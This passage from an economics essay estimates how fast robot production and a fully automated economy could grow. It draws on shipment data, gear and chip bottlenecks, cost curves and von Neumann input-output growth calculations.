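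It also matters which tasks people keep. Jones and Tonetti list several that people may keep for decades, including caring for a confused patient at night, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. Only rewiring has much to do with making machines, and robots could mostly avoid old buildings by wiring new ones designed to make the job easy. The stock of machines could therefore grow rapidly while consumption rose more slowly, as in the economy that Trammell and Korinek describe.

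### How far freed workers could stretch

Binder expects twenty-fold growth if people must still do one task in 20, but this depends on workers changing jobs. If 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, each task has five workers. When machines take over 19 of the tasks, the 95 freed workers can join the five on the last one. That task can then run at 20 times its old rate, and so can the whole economy if the machines keep up. Binder expects someone to have automated the last task too by the time the economy has grown that much, which takes a little over four doublings.

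The equations of the weak-links model can also give Binder's answer, although the two seem to conflict. Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines could do unlimited amounts of 95% of tasks while the same workers did the other 5%. If the workers freed by automation also move to that 5%, the result is twenty times as large.

| Elasticity between tasks | Rise in output if freed workers do not move | Rise if all of them move |
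|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (a fixed recipe) | None | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

A fixed recipe is probably the safest assumption for a rapid build-out, because a robot with three of its four motors is little use. Under that assumption, Binder's figure of 20 is correct if everyone can do the remaining work. Workers also move freely in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, so the slow growth there comes from machines taking over the remaining tasks only gradually.

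In practice, not all of the 95 freed workers could move to the last task. If half could learn it, output could rise 10.5-fold before labour ran short again. If only one in ten could, it would rise 2.9-fold, or about one and a half doublings. A task that needs rare skills could therefore stop the expansion within two years if output were doubling annually.

Training also takes time. The Samsung engineer reports that a quick course for entry-level chip technicians takes 8–10 weeks, and a full qualification about two years. If each qualified technician could train one newcomer at a time, a ten-week course would let the workforce double five times a year. A two-year course would let it double only every two years, half as fast as the machines in Binder's central estimate. The engineer expects AGI to speed up this training considerably. The trials described earlier give this some support, because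 AI guidance helped beginners most, and retrained office workers would be beginners.

Experience on real projects is harder to replace. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity*, the United States and Europe had not built chip plants on the present scale for decades, so many projects now have to rely on crews who have seldom built one. This lowers productivity and slows construction. Dwarkesh suggests that labour could become the most acute shortage in building data centres, because nobody can manufacture more electricians. These shortages arise in an ordinary investment boom, before any industry has tried to double every year.

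However, the last tasks left to people may not require years of training. As Moravec observed, robots often struggle with things that almost any adult can do, such as plugging in a loose cable. If most of the remaining tasks were like this, people could learn them in days and Binder's twenty-fold figure would be about right. The limit would come much sooner if most of them were like repairing a chip-making machine.

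### Would advanced chips be the missing part?

Every robot needs chips, and few products are harder to make. A modern chip plant costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. A typical plant has 1,200 tools that cost millions of dollars each, according to Isaacs's (2025) testimony to the US Senate's finance committee. The industry uses more than 50 types of tool, many of which contain hundreds or thousands of subsystems, such as lasers, optics and control chips. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips.

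Commenters under Binder's first post thought these chips might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips make up only a small fraction of the capital in a fast-growing economy, even if they cost far more than expected, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delivery times. But he was describing an economy whose industries were already in the right proportions, and he admitted that he had not studied chips in detail. A bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the broader sectors in his data.

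One commenter answered that everything depended on whether enormous spending could speed up such a complicated industry. Chips might not run short at the first doubling, but they could by the fourth. Binder's argument is limited here for the same reason as in the bearings example. Because chips are a small share of cost, society can afford to pay a lot for more of them, but that doesn't guarantee that manufacturers can supply them. The cost also matters more than Binder's August essay suggests. In his first post, he calculates that if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years, assuming plants run their present hours.

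The number of chips the robots would need is very uncertain. Binder assumes that one server with eight AI processors can replace about 130 workers. Replacing all 165 million American workers would then take about 1.3 million servers, or 10 million processors. But this figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were a hundred times larger, replacing the same workforce would take about a billion processors. Binder agrees that growth would slow severely if computing cost a thousand times more, though he expects such costs to fall quickly.

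The Samsung engineer doubts that even AGI with capable humanoid robots would help the industry much in the first two or three years. The engineer defines AGI as AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and estimates that it would raise annual growth in advanced chip output from 14% to about 17–18%. More technicians would add little to plants that are already automated. The harder problem is yield, the share of chips that work. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and a wafer can take months to pass through all the steps. AI could analyse each failure much faster, but it would still have to wait for the next batch.

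At 17–18% annual growth, chip output would double about every four years. If robots needed these chips and could not use them more efficiently, growth in physical output would eventually slow to the same rate. That would still be about five times as fast as 3% annual growth, but much slower than doubling every year.

The engineer calls the estimate a guess, and it covers only the first few years. Many of the obstacles would delay growth without limiting how many chip plants companies could build at once. ASML's machines are a more serious limit because the company and its specialised suppliers would have to expand first. The engineer would reconsider if AGI helped ASML make more than 200 of these machines a year within two years.

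Another commenter pointed out that chips with larger features don't need ASML's most advanced machines and should be much easier to make in quantity. Such chips could run motors and sensors. They could also run the AI that controls the robots if each robot needs little enough computing, but the estimates differ most on how much it needs.

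## How many robots are made today, what they cost and how fast output could rise

Companies still make few of the general-purpose robots that the loop needs, so shortages of chips or bearings would take a while to appear. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates current output and how quickly it could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs.

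### Production up to 2025

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Of the robots on this list, arms do most of the factory work, and their numbers are growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted 542,076 new industrial robots in 2024 (*Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*, 2025) and more than 600,000 in 2025, a rise of 11% (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). China installed 354,000 of the 2025 robots. The number in use rose by 9% to 5 million, which implies that nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The federation forecasts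 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year, or one doubling a decade.

Humanoid production has grown much faster. Extending its trend to 2031 gives about 75 million a year, but Denain and Rivière put little trust in that number, partly because a tiny industry can double easily. Wessling (2026), in *What does Unitree Robotics’ IPO mean for the humanoid industry?*, reports that the Chinese company Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023 and 5,215 in 2025. A single firm with a popular new model can produce such growth, but going from 500,000 robots to a million takes new factories and suppliers.

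The other reason is that few buyers put humanoids to work. Wessling reports that about 70% of Unitree's humanoids went to universities and research institutions. Even the company's industrial sales came mainly from robots that greet visitors and guide tours, according to Tech Buzz China's *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?*. Laboratories and reception desks will need a limited number of robots. Analysts at the bank HSBC, quoted in Fortune (2026), suspect that the surge in shipments is "illusionary" and doubt that it can last another year or two unless the robots' AI improves significantly.

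Hobbyists and researchers have launched a large industry before, though. In *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026) compare Unitree with the drone maker DJI. DJI's 2013 Phantom drone had no built-in camera and could fly for ten minutes, yet by 2016–17 drone makers were shipping 6.4 million units. The comparison supports continued growth only if humanoids become useful, as drones did once they carried steady cameras. Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is beginning, but they estimate that only a little over 250 Unitree robots are doing real work.

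### Shipments and targets in 2026

The boom continued in the first half of 2026, when makers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids by the research firm IDC's count, reported in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). That was 5.3 times as many as a year earlier, so shipments doubled about every five months. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives lower counts from two other firms, 19,100 and just over 22,000. Even the lowest count exceeds Epoch's estimate for all of 2025.

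Chinese industry groups report much higher numbers. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites one group's count of 30,000 shipments by Chinese makers alone, and another's of more than 40,000. Different definitions of a humanoid may explain part of the gap. Unitree, for example, excludes two-armed wheeled robots from its humanoid total, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). About 50,000 a year is a reasonable working estimate of the current rate, but the true rate could be nearly twice that.

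The next table separates robots that companies have made or sold from the capacity they hope to have.

| Company | Humanoids made, shipped or sold | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | 8,600–9,700 shipped in the first half of 2026; 20,000 made in total by September | – |
| Unitree (China) | 5,215 sold in 2025 | – |
| UBTech (China) | 1,079 sold in 2025 | – |
| Figure (US) | About 150 shipped in 2025 | – |
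| Agility (US) | About 150 shipped in 2025 | 10,000 a year |
| Tesla (US) | None sold to outside customers | 1 million a year in California; 10 million a year in Texas in the long term |

AgiBot itself supplied its higher shipment number and its production total, which appear in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The numbers for Figure and Agility come from Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*.

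Tesla has by far the largest plans. In October 2026 it began early production of its humanoid robot, Optimus, in Fremont, California. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that most of a line designed for a million robots a year is in place. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expects to need at least another year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week, because parts of the design are still changing. He says the unsolved problems include the robot's AI, hands and durability. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla is also preparing a line in Texas.

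None of this is a forecast of output. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that Tesla's October update contained no production target. The first 10,000 to 20,000 robots would do no paid work, because Tesla wants them to practise tasks and collect training data. In early December, Musk said Optimus could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026).

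### Prices and production costs

The cheap humanoids that make headlines are usually small, and full-sized ones cost many times more. Unitree's G1, which is about as tall as a child, starts at $13,500, and its even smaller R1 Air starts at 29,900 yuan, or about $4,400.

| Class | Example | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| Small humanoid | Unitree G1 | From $13,500 |
| Full-sized humanoid | Unitree H1 | About $90,000 at launch |
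| Full-sized humanoid for factories | UBTech Walker S2 | More than $240,000 |
| Quadruped | Unitree Go2 | From $1,600 |
| Industrial arm | World average | About $31,000 |

The average for arms is rough. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the value of installations at $16.7 billion. The average is that value divided by the number of arms installed in 2024, assuming both figures are for the same year.

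The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Much of that fall comes from selling a smaller robot. In 2023 the company sold only the full-sized H1, and it released the smaller G1 the next year. It is not clear how much cheaper a full-sized robot has become.

A robot can cost far less to make than it sells for. Knuhtsen and colleagues broke the G1's design down into components and priced each one with manufacturers and buyers. They put the robot's typical price before tax at $27,300, presumably for better-equipped versions than the $13,500 one. They put Unitree's gross margin at 67%, which implies a production cost of about $9,000. Actuators, the motorised joints that move the limbs, make up 50–70% of a humanoid's parts cost.

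The G1 already sells for less than the $30,000 robot in Binder's example, but it cannot do a person's job around the clock, as Binder's robot would. Early units could carry 2–3 kilograms for only a few minutes before they overheated and needed half an hour to recover, though Knuhtsen and colleagues find that later ones run cooler. The Walker S2, which UBTech built for factories, costs eight times as much as Binder's robot. Even if it could match a $30-an-hour worker, it would need to work 8,000 hours, or about eleven months nonstop, to earn back its price.

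### How long it takes to build a robot factory

If demand suddenly became enormous, the first delay would be construction. Denain and Rivière think a new robot plant in China could start up within six to nine months if spending were unlimited, although 10–12 months is more usual. Their best comparison is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, and much of the work is installing and testing equipment once the building is up. Converting an American car plant to make robots would take six to ten months.

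The number of factories needed to make 10 million humanoids a year looks manageable. Agility's plant in Oregon covers 70,000 square feet and is meant to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that, or 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car factory. At that rate, 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

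On these numbers, each factory worker would produce roughly 80 to 250 robots a year, so people could staff final assembly of the first large wave of robots without much trouble. The estimate doesn't count the workers who make the parts.

### Why gears could run short

Cameras, batteries, wiring and ordinary bearings would be easy to get, because other industries already use them in vast quantities. Precision reducers, the sets of gears between a motor and a joint, are the part most likely to run short. An electric motor spins fast but with little twisting force (torque), while a knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy leg. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns 3,000 revolutions a minute into 30 and, after friction losses, multiplies the torque almost a hundredfold. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, depending on the design.

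Denain and Rivière compare world production of each type with what one fairly simple humanoid needs.

| Type of reducer | Where a humanoid uses it | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids this could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

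The current supply of reducers therefore caps production at about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if other customers, such as makers of industrial arms, get none. Humanoid output is now about 50,000 a year, so it could double three times before coming near the cap. If it kept doubling every six months, it would reach the cap around the end of 2027. Tesla's California line alone would need twice the current supply of reducers if Optimus used the same mix of gears. The next limits are torque sensors, with world output sufficient for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and planetary roller screws, with enough for 1.5 million.

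The cap is firmer for some robot designs than for others. Unitree uses large motors with small planetary gearboxes, usually with ratios below 20 to 1. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that such gearboxes can cost up to 80% less than strain-wave gears and that many suppliers can cut them on common machines. The planetary reducers in Epoch's count are high-precision, so switching to the simpler kind would loosen one of the two tightest limits. However, the motor then has to supply more of the torque, which is why the early G1s overheated.

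The need for dexterous hands, however, could lower the cap. Denain and Rivière's robot has simple hands, and they estimate that highly dexterous ones could triple the number of reducers or more. Existing suppliers may also lack the equipment to make gears small enough for fingers. According to Lambert, a Tesla engineer said the hand and the robot's custom gears still need work. If factory jobs require dexterous hands, as Brooks expects, gears could limit production to well below 500,000. If grippers are good enough, the cap is probably too low.

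Gear makers would also expand. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times coarser than the features on advanced chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to grow at least fourfold by 2030 under existing plans, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times.

### How many robots a surge in demand could produce by 2030

Denain and Rivière studied past emergencies to see how fast industry responds to them. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. For tanks, the yearly multiple rose from 2.6 to 4.5. In the cases they consider most comparable, this multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Two of their six main cases fall outside this range. Synthetic rubber production went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, while the yearly multiple for small drones rose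 by only a fifth after Russia invaded Ukraine.

They apply this range to a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. By then, humanoid output would have doubled twice more from its early 2026 rate, to about 200,000 a year. If output then grew at wartime rates, it would reach 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

The second method, based on factories and gears, gives a lower estimate because companies would spend much of 2028 building plants, leaving only about two years for rapid expansion.

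| Humanoids per year at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | Gear output grows about as planned |
| 5–10 million | Plausible | Gear output grows 10 to 20 times, and several waves of factories open on schedule |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Gear output grows about 30 times, and robots probably have simple hands |

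The second method deserves more weight for humanoids, because their output cannot grow at a wartime rate without enough machines to cut the gears. Quadrupeds need fewer small gears and start from a larger base, so the central estimate for them is 8 to 15 million a year.

These figures are production rates at the end of 2030, not the number of robots in use, and they assume capable robots arrive by the end of 2027. If 10 million humanoids worked nonstop at human speed, they would work as many hours as 42 million people on a 40-hour week. That is about 2% of the labour of the world's two billion manual workers, so the first three years would hardly change the world's supply of physical work.

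Denain and Rivière mostly leave out the loop. They assume that people design, build and staff the factories, though they expect robots to shorten the schedule by helping to make more robots after the first few waves. Their estimates therefore describe how large the robot workforce could be when the loop begins to matter.

### From $100,000 to a dollar an hour

Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* looks further ahead, to production of a billion robots a year. He calls his numbers order-of-magnitude estimates, and some steps in his reasoning are much better supported than others.

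He begins with a humanoid that costs $100,000 when companies make about 10,000 a year. Costs in many industries follow an experience curve, meaning that unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Todd assumes 20%, the rate for solar energy. A thousandfold rise in production is ten doublings, so the cost becomes

$100,000 × 0.8^10 = $10,700

or about $11,000, which Todd rounds to $10,000. The result depends heavily on the 20%. Todd gives a range of 5–40% for other industries, and over ten doublings a 5% rate would leave the robot at $60,000 while a 40% rate would bring it down to $600. The starting price matters too. A robot as expensive as the Walker S2 would still cost about $26,000 after the same ten doublings.

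Unitree's prices give some support to the 20% fall per doubling. Its cheapest quadruped cost $45,000 in 2018 and costs $1,600 now, a fall that would take 15 doublings at 20% each. The company has sold roughly 36,000 quadrupeds since 2022, or about 15 doublings counting from a single robot, so the real rate was probably at least 20%, though the newer models are smaller, which may explain part of the fall. The price of the G1 humanoid fell from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 18 months. If that fall began when Unitree had sold about 400 humanoids and ended near its 10,000th, the price fell about 12% per doubling. Prices can also drop because a company accepts a lower margin, so these figures don't measure production cost directly.

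Todd then suggests that the robot's price could fall another tenfold, to $1,000, because it contains about a tenth as much material as a car. He doubles this to $2,000 to allow for the parts that control fine movement. This step is weaker because gears and motors account for most of the cost of the robot's parts, and materials are a small part of what a precision gear costs.

To get an hourly cost, Todd spreads the purchase price over three years of nonstop work, about 26,000 hours. He adds maintenance, at a third of the purchase price each year, and electricity, at 0.3 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. For the AI he starts at $10 an hour, based on what OpenAI charged for its o1 model, and assumes that better algorithms cut that cost to a third every year. The first column below shows the result of applying these assumptions to his starting price.

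| Cost per hour | $100,000 robot at the start | $10,000 robot after six years | $2,000 robot after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $3.80 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance | $3.80 | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| AI | $10.00 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | About $17.60 | $0.80 | $0.20 |

So a $100,000 robot that could fully replace a $30-an-hour worker would already be worth buying, and further price cuts would mainly extend the market to places with lower wages. The main doubt is whether the robot would last the assumed three years. Musk still talks about making sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month. If a $10,000 robot lasted only a month, the purchase price alone would come to nearly $14 an hour.

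### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

At these costs, Todd thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year, provided they can truly do people's jobs. For supply he turns to the car industry, which switched to planes and tanks during the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If half of that capacity survived the conversion and a robot weighed 80 kilograms, the same plants could make

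135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80 = 844 million robots

which Todd rounds to a billion and thinks possible in perhaps under five years.

Todd's estimate assumes that a kilogram of robot is no harder to make than a kilogram of car. Denain and Rivière's numbers suggest it is harder, since a robot factory makes about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars, even though robots are much lighter. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Robot plants may become more productive than Agility's, which is small and new. But a billion humanoids would also need about 2,000 times the current supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers, which car plants don't make.

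A reader of Todd's essay raises a similar objection about manufacturing. Car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, and a missing part shuts them down. The reader compares robots to precision chipmaking equipment, which people build by hand and calibrate slowly, and expects the move to mass production to take 20 years. That seems too pessimistic now that AgiBot has made 20,000 humanoids, but it may be right for robots with very dexterous hands, which nobody yet makes in large numbers.

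Todd accepts that his five-year estimate may be wrong. He notes that if car plants prove unsuitable, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years, even if output doubled annually, as Tesla's car production did in many years. Starting from today's 50,000 a year, it would take about 14 years.

He also guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history. At ten times faster, robot output would have to double about every five weeks, but the fastest new factory takes at least six months to build. At twice as fast, output would double every six months, which is about the pace that humanoid makers have kept up from their very small base.

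## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself

Makers of humanoid robots can grow so fast because the steel, electricity and factory space they buy are a tiny share of what the economy supplies. In an industrial explosion, the suppliers would have to double too, so the growth rate would depend on how quickly all the mines, power stations, factories and robots could together build a second set of themselves.

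### How long a robot takes to earn back its price

The simplest estimate starts from what a robot could earn. In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoids that cost what today's do but can perform any physical task. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would work three times as many hours, and they assume that good AI direction would also make it twice as productive per hour as the average worker. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months. Binder's $30,000 robot would do about $260,000 worth of work a year without any extra skill, so it would earn back its cost in only six weeks.

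The economy would take much longer to double. A robot's earnings can buy a second robot only if some factory has room to build it, and today's price covers only a sliver of that factory's cost, because the manufacturer spreads the cost over perhaps ten years of production. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if the number of robots doubled every year, the factory would have to pay for itself within a year, so each robot would carry ten times as much of its cost. For their $100,000 robot, the doubling time T in years then has to satisfy

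$240,000 × T = other costs + factory costs × 10/T

where the two kinds of cost add up to $100,000 at today's ten-year spread.

| Share of the price that pays for factories and their equipment | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 20% | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years |
| All of it | 2.0 years |

Even a modest share more than doubles the answer. The relevant share is also larger than it appears in a robot maker's accounts, because a small part of the price of steel pays for the steelworks and a large part of the price of electricity pays for the power station.

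Davidson and Hadshar also expect rushed construction to be expensive, because a five-month doubling would mean building factories in weeks. These two corrections raise their estimate of the doubling time to one or two years. They then cut it to about a year or less, because they expect AI to replace the engineers and managers whose pay is included in the robot's price. This step assumes that such pay is half the cost of a robot, which is a guess. They put less weight on this method than on the next.

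Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows the gap between payback and doubling for whole industries. Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment and buildings would take to produce enough of the industry's product to replace themselves, also counting what its suppliers use.

| Industry | Payback time |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days |
| Electric power | 30 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days |
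| Iron and steel | 18 days |
| Computing | 10 days |

The economy containing all these industries takes about seven months to double. A steel industry can produce the steel for a second steel industry in 18 days, but the new plants also need machinery, buildings and power, and the industries that supply those need steel. A payback time therefore sets only an upper limit on growth. (These figures assume that factories run around the clock and have got rid of offices and other things that only people need, so they are faster than Binder's main results.)

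### What American factories produce each year

A second estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. Value added is a factory's sales minus the cost of the materials, energy and services it buys. According to Davidson and Hadshar, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Their note has "bn" for both figures, evidently by mistake.) If all that value took the form of new factories, the sector would take about two years (5.4/2.6) to match the value of the buildings and equipment it already has.

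Simple division ignores compounding. New factories would start producing more factories before the two years were up, so the sector would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year and double in 0.69/0.48, or 1.4 years. But some of the value added would have to go to replacing worn-out equipment. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall to 0.38 a year and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years, close to the original two-year estimate.

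Manufacturing has had a ratio like this without doubling every two years. Davidson and Hadshar say this is because only a small fraction of today's capital makes more capital and because factories need human operators. Their estimate removes both limits. It assumes that each dollar of consumer goods, such as breakfast cereal, could have been a dollar of capital goods, such as lathes, and it leaves out wages, which they put very roughly at half the cost of producing capital. They think running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of the robots that replaced the workers.

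They then apply the two- to fourfold speed-up they expect from AI management, which gives a doubling time of a year or less. Without that speed-up, the ratio supports a doubling time of one and a half to two years. They add that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. But those industries could draw on a far larger economy, as humanoid makers can now. Their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years", which is more cautious than the year or so they give elsewhere.

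### The von Neumann growth rate

The manufacturing ratio doesn't show whether mines, builders and power companies could keep up. The mathematics for that question long predates the debate about AI. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, von Neumann (1945) described an economy as a set of processes that turn some goods into others, and asked how fast the whole set could expand.

*Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) describes a model with two main assumptions. Doubling the inputs of any process doubles its output, and every input must be something the economy produced earlier. The economy's maximum growth rate is the largest factor by which the supply of every good can grow at once, so a surplus of most goods does not help if one of them lags behind. When De Martino and colleagues studied large random networks of this kind, they found that the fastest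 expansion used only a small fraction of the available processes and left very little for anyone to consume.

Applying the model to a real economy requires knowing what each industry uses. Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables for this in the 1930s. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years about what they buy, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into a table with a row and a column for each industry. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

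Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines these tables with records of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The calculation uses a list of outputs and three tables of numbers, or matrices:

- **x** is the list of what each industry produces in a year.
- **A** gives the materials, parts and services each industry uses up per dollar of output.
- **D** gives what it must buy per dollar of output to replace worn-out capital (depreciation).
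- **B** gives the capital it must own per dollar of yearly output.

If owners reinvest everything, the economy grows at the rate g that solves

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here I is the identity matrix, so Ix is total output. The left side is the amount of each product left after subtracting what production and replacement use. The right side is the new capital that all industries together need to grow at rate g. Many pairs of g and x may solve the equation, but in a connected economy only one has a positive output for every industry. In that pair, g is the von Neumann growth rate and x gives the relative sizes the industries must have.

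An economy with only two industries, machines and materials, shows how this works. Each unit of machines takes 0.4 units of materials to make. All capital consists of machines. Producing one unit of machines a year takes 0.8 units of capital, and producing one unit of materials a year takes 1.5. A tenth of all capital wears out each year. If the economy makes 100 machines a year, it looks like this:

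| | Machine industry | Materials industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per year | 100 | 40 | – |
| Machines in use | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Machines that wear out per year | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Of the 100 new machines, 14 replace old ones and 86 add to the stock of 140. With m for the output of machines and s for the output of materials, the matrix equation becomes

machines: m − 0.08m − 0.15s = g(0.8m + 1.5s)

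materials: s − 0.4m = 0

Putting s = 0.4m into the first line gives 0.86m = 1.4gm, so g = 0.86/1.4 = 0.61 a year. The economy doubles in 0.69/0.61, or 1.1 years. Counting only the machine industry, and leaving out the machines that materials plants need, would give a growth rate nearly twice as high. Payback estimates contain the same kind of error.

With a single industry, the equation reduces to value added minus depreciation, divided by capital. This is the manufacturing ratio with depreciation subtracted, so Binder's calculation is a 398-industry version of Davidson and Hadshar's. Both also use data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so their agreement should count for less.

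### Results for the American economy

To estimate the cost of replacing workers, Binder adds robot manufacturing and data centres to the 398 industries. He treats robot manufacturing as a blend of existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. A $30,000 robot running nonstop replaces about four people who work normal hours and cost $70,000 a year each, so replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about ten cents' worth of robot. Data centres add about five cents. He also counts roads, water systems and public power stations, which raises the capital stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

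The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours the factories run. Machines that run longer each produce more, which reduces every entry in B. If the machines in the two-industry example ran 40% longer, the same output would need 100 machines instead of 140, and growth would rise from 0.61 to about 0.9.

Binder revised his figures in May 2026, using more realistic assumptions about robots and computing, which moderately lowered the growth rates. The table gives the revised annual rates.

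| How hard factories run | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | At ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| No idle machines during present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency running, day and night with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At expected costs, the economy doubles in 1.2 years with present hours and in about 10 or 11 months with emergency running. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between emergency running and the 168-hour week, because robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews. The last row rests on very demanding assumptions. Building sites, which now work about 40 hours a week, would never stop, and no tool would ever need changing.

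Binder assumes that machines wear out with age rather than use. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be only a little lower, by 2.5 percentage points with emergency running and about 9 points with the 168-hour week.

Replacing workers costs little compared with everything else the economy has to build. Free robots and computing would raise the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61 at present hours. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the economy would double in 1.5 years with emergency running, so the estimate does not depend on Tesla or anyone else meeting a target price.

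Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, not including China, using coarser tables with 45 industries. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he distrusts, the average rate is 0.54, which means doubling in 1.3 years. The United States rate is also 0.54, about 11% below its rate on the detailed tables. Germany is slowest at 0.39 and France fastest at 0.68. French factories are unlikely to be able to copy themselves nearly twice as fast as German ones, so much of this spread probably reflects how countries measure their capital. If so, any single figure could be off by about a third.

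### How construction delays slow growth

The equation so far includes no delay between making a machine and using it. In practice, steel for a new factory may sit in a half-finished building for a year. Ordinary accounts include a charge for this delay, but it is small at today's interest rates. At 5%, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of capital goods. In an economy that doubles every ten months, materials tied up for two years would miss more than two doublings.

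Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a formula for an economy with a single industry:

g = k·e^(−g·lag)

Here k is the growth rate without delays and lag is the wait in years. Machines that start work today were produced one lag ago, when the economy was e^(−g·lag) times its present size, so they add proportionally less to the present stock. Because g appears on both sides, solving the formula takes repeated guesses. With k = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, guessing 0.59 gives 0.8 × e^(−0.295), which is also about 0.59. The delay lengthens the doubling time from about 10 months to 14.

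| Delay | Growth if k = 0.8 | Growth if k = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Delays reduce growth more when it is faster. Without delays, doubling k doubles the growth rate, but with a two-year delay it raises the rate by only about 40%. Improving the machines therefore brings smaller and smaller gains unless construction also speeds up.

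The relevant delay is how long materials sit in an unfinished factory, which averages about half the construction time because builders install some of them just before the factory opens. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish a factory in three to six months, so the average delay would be about two or three months.

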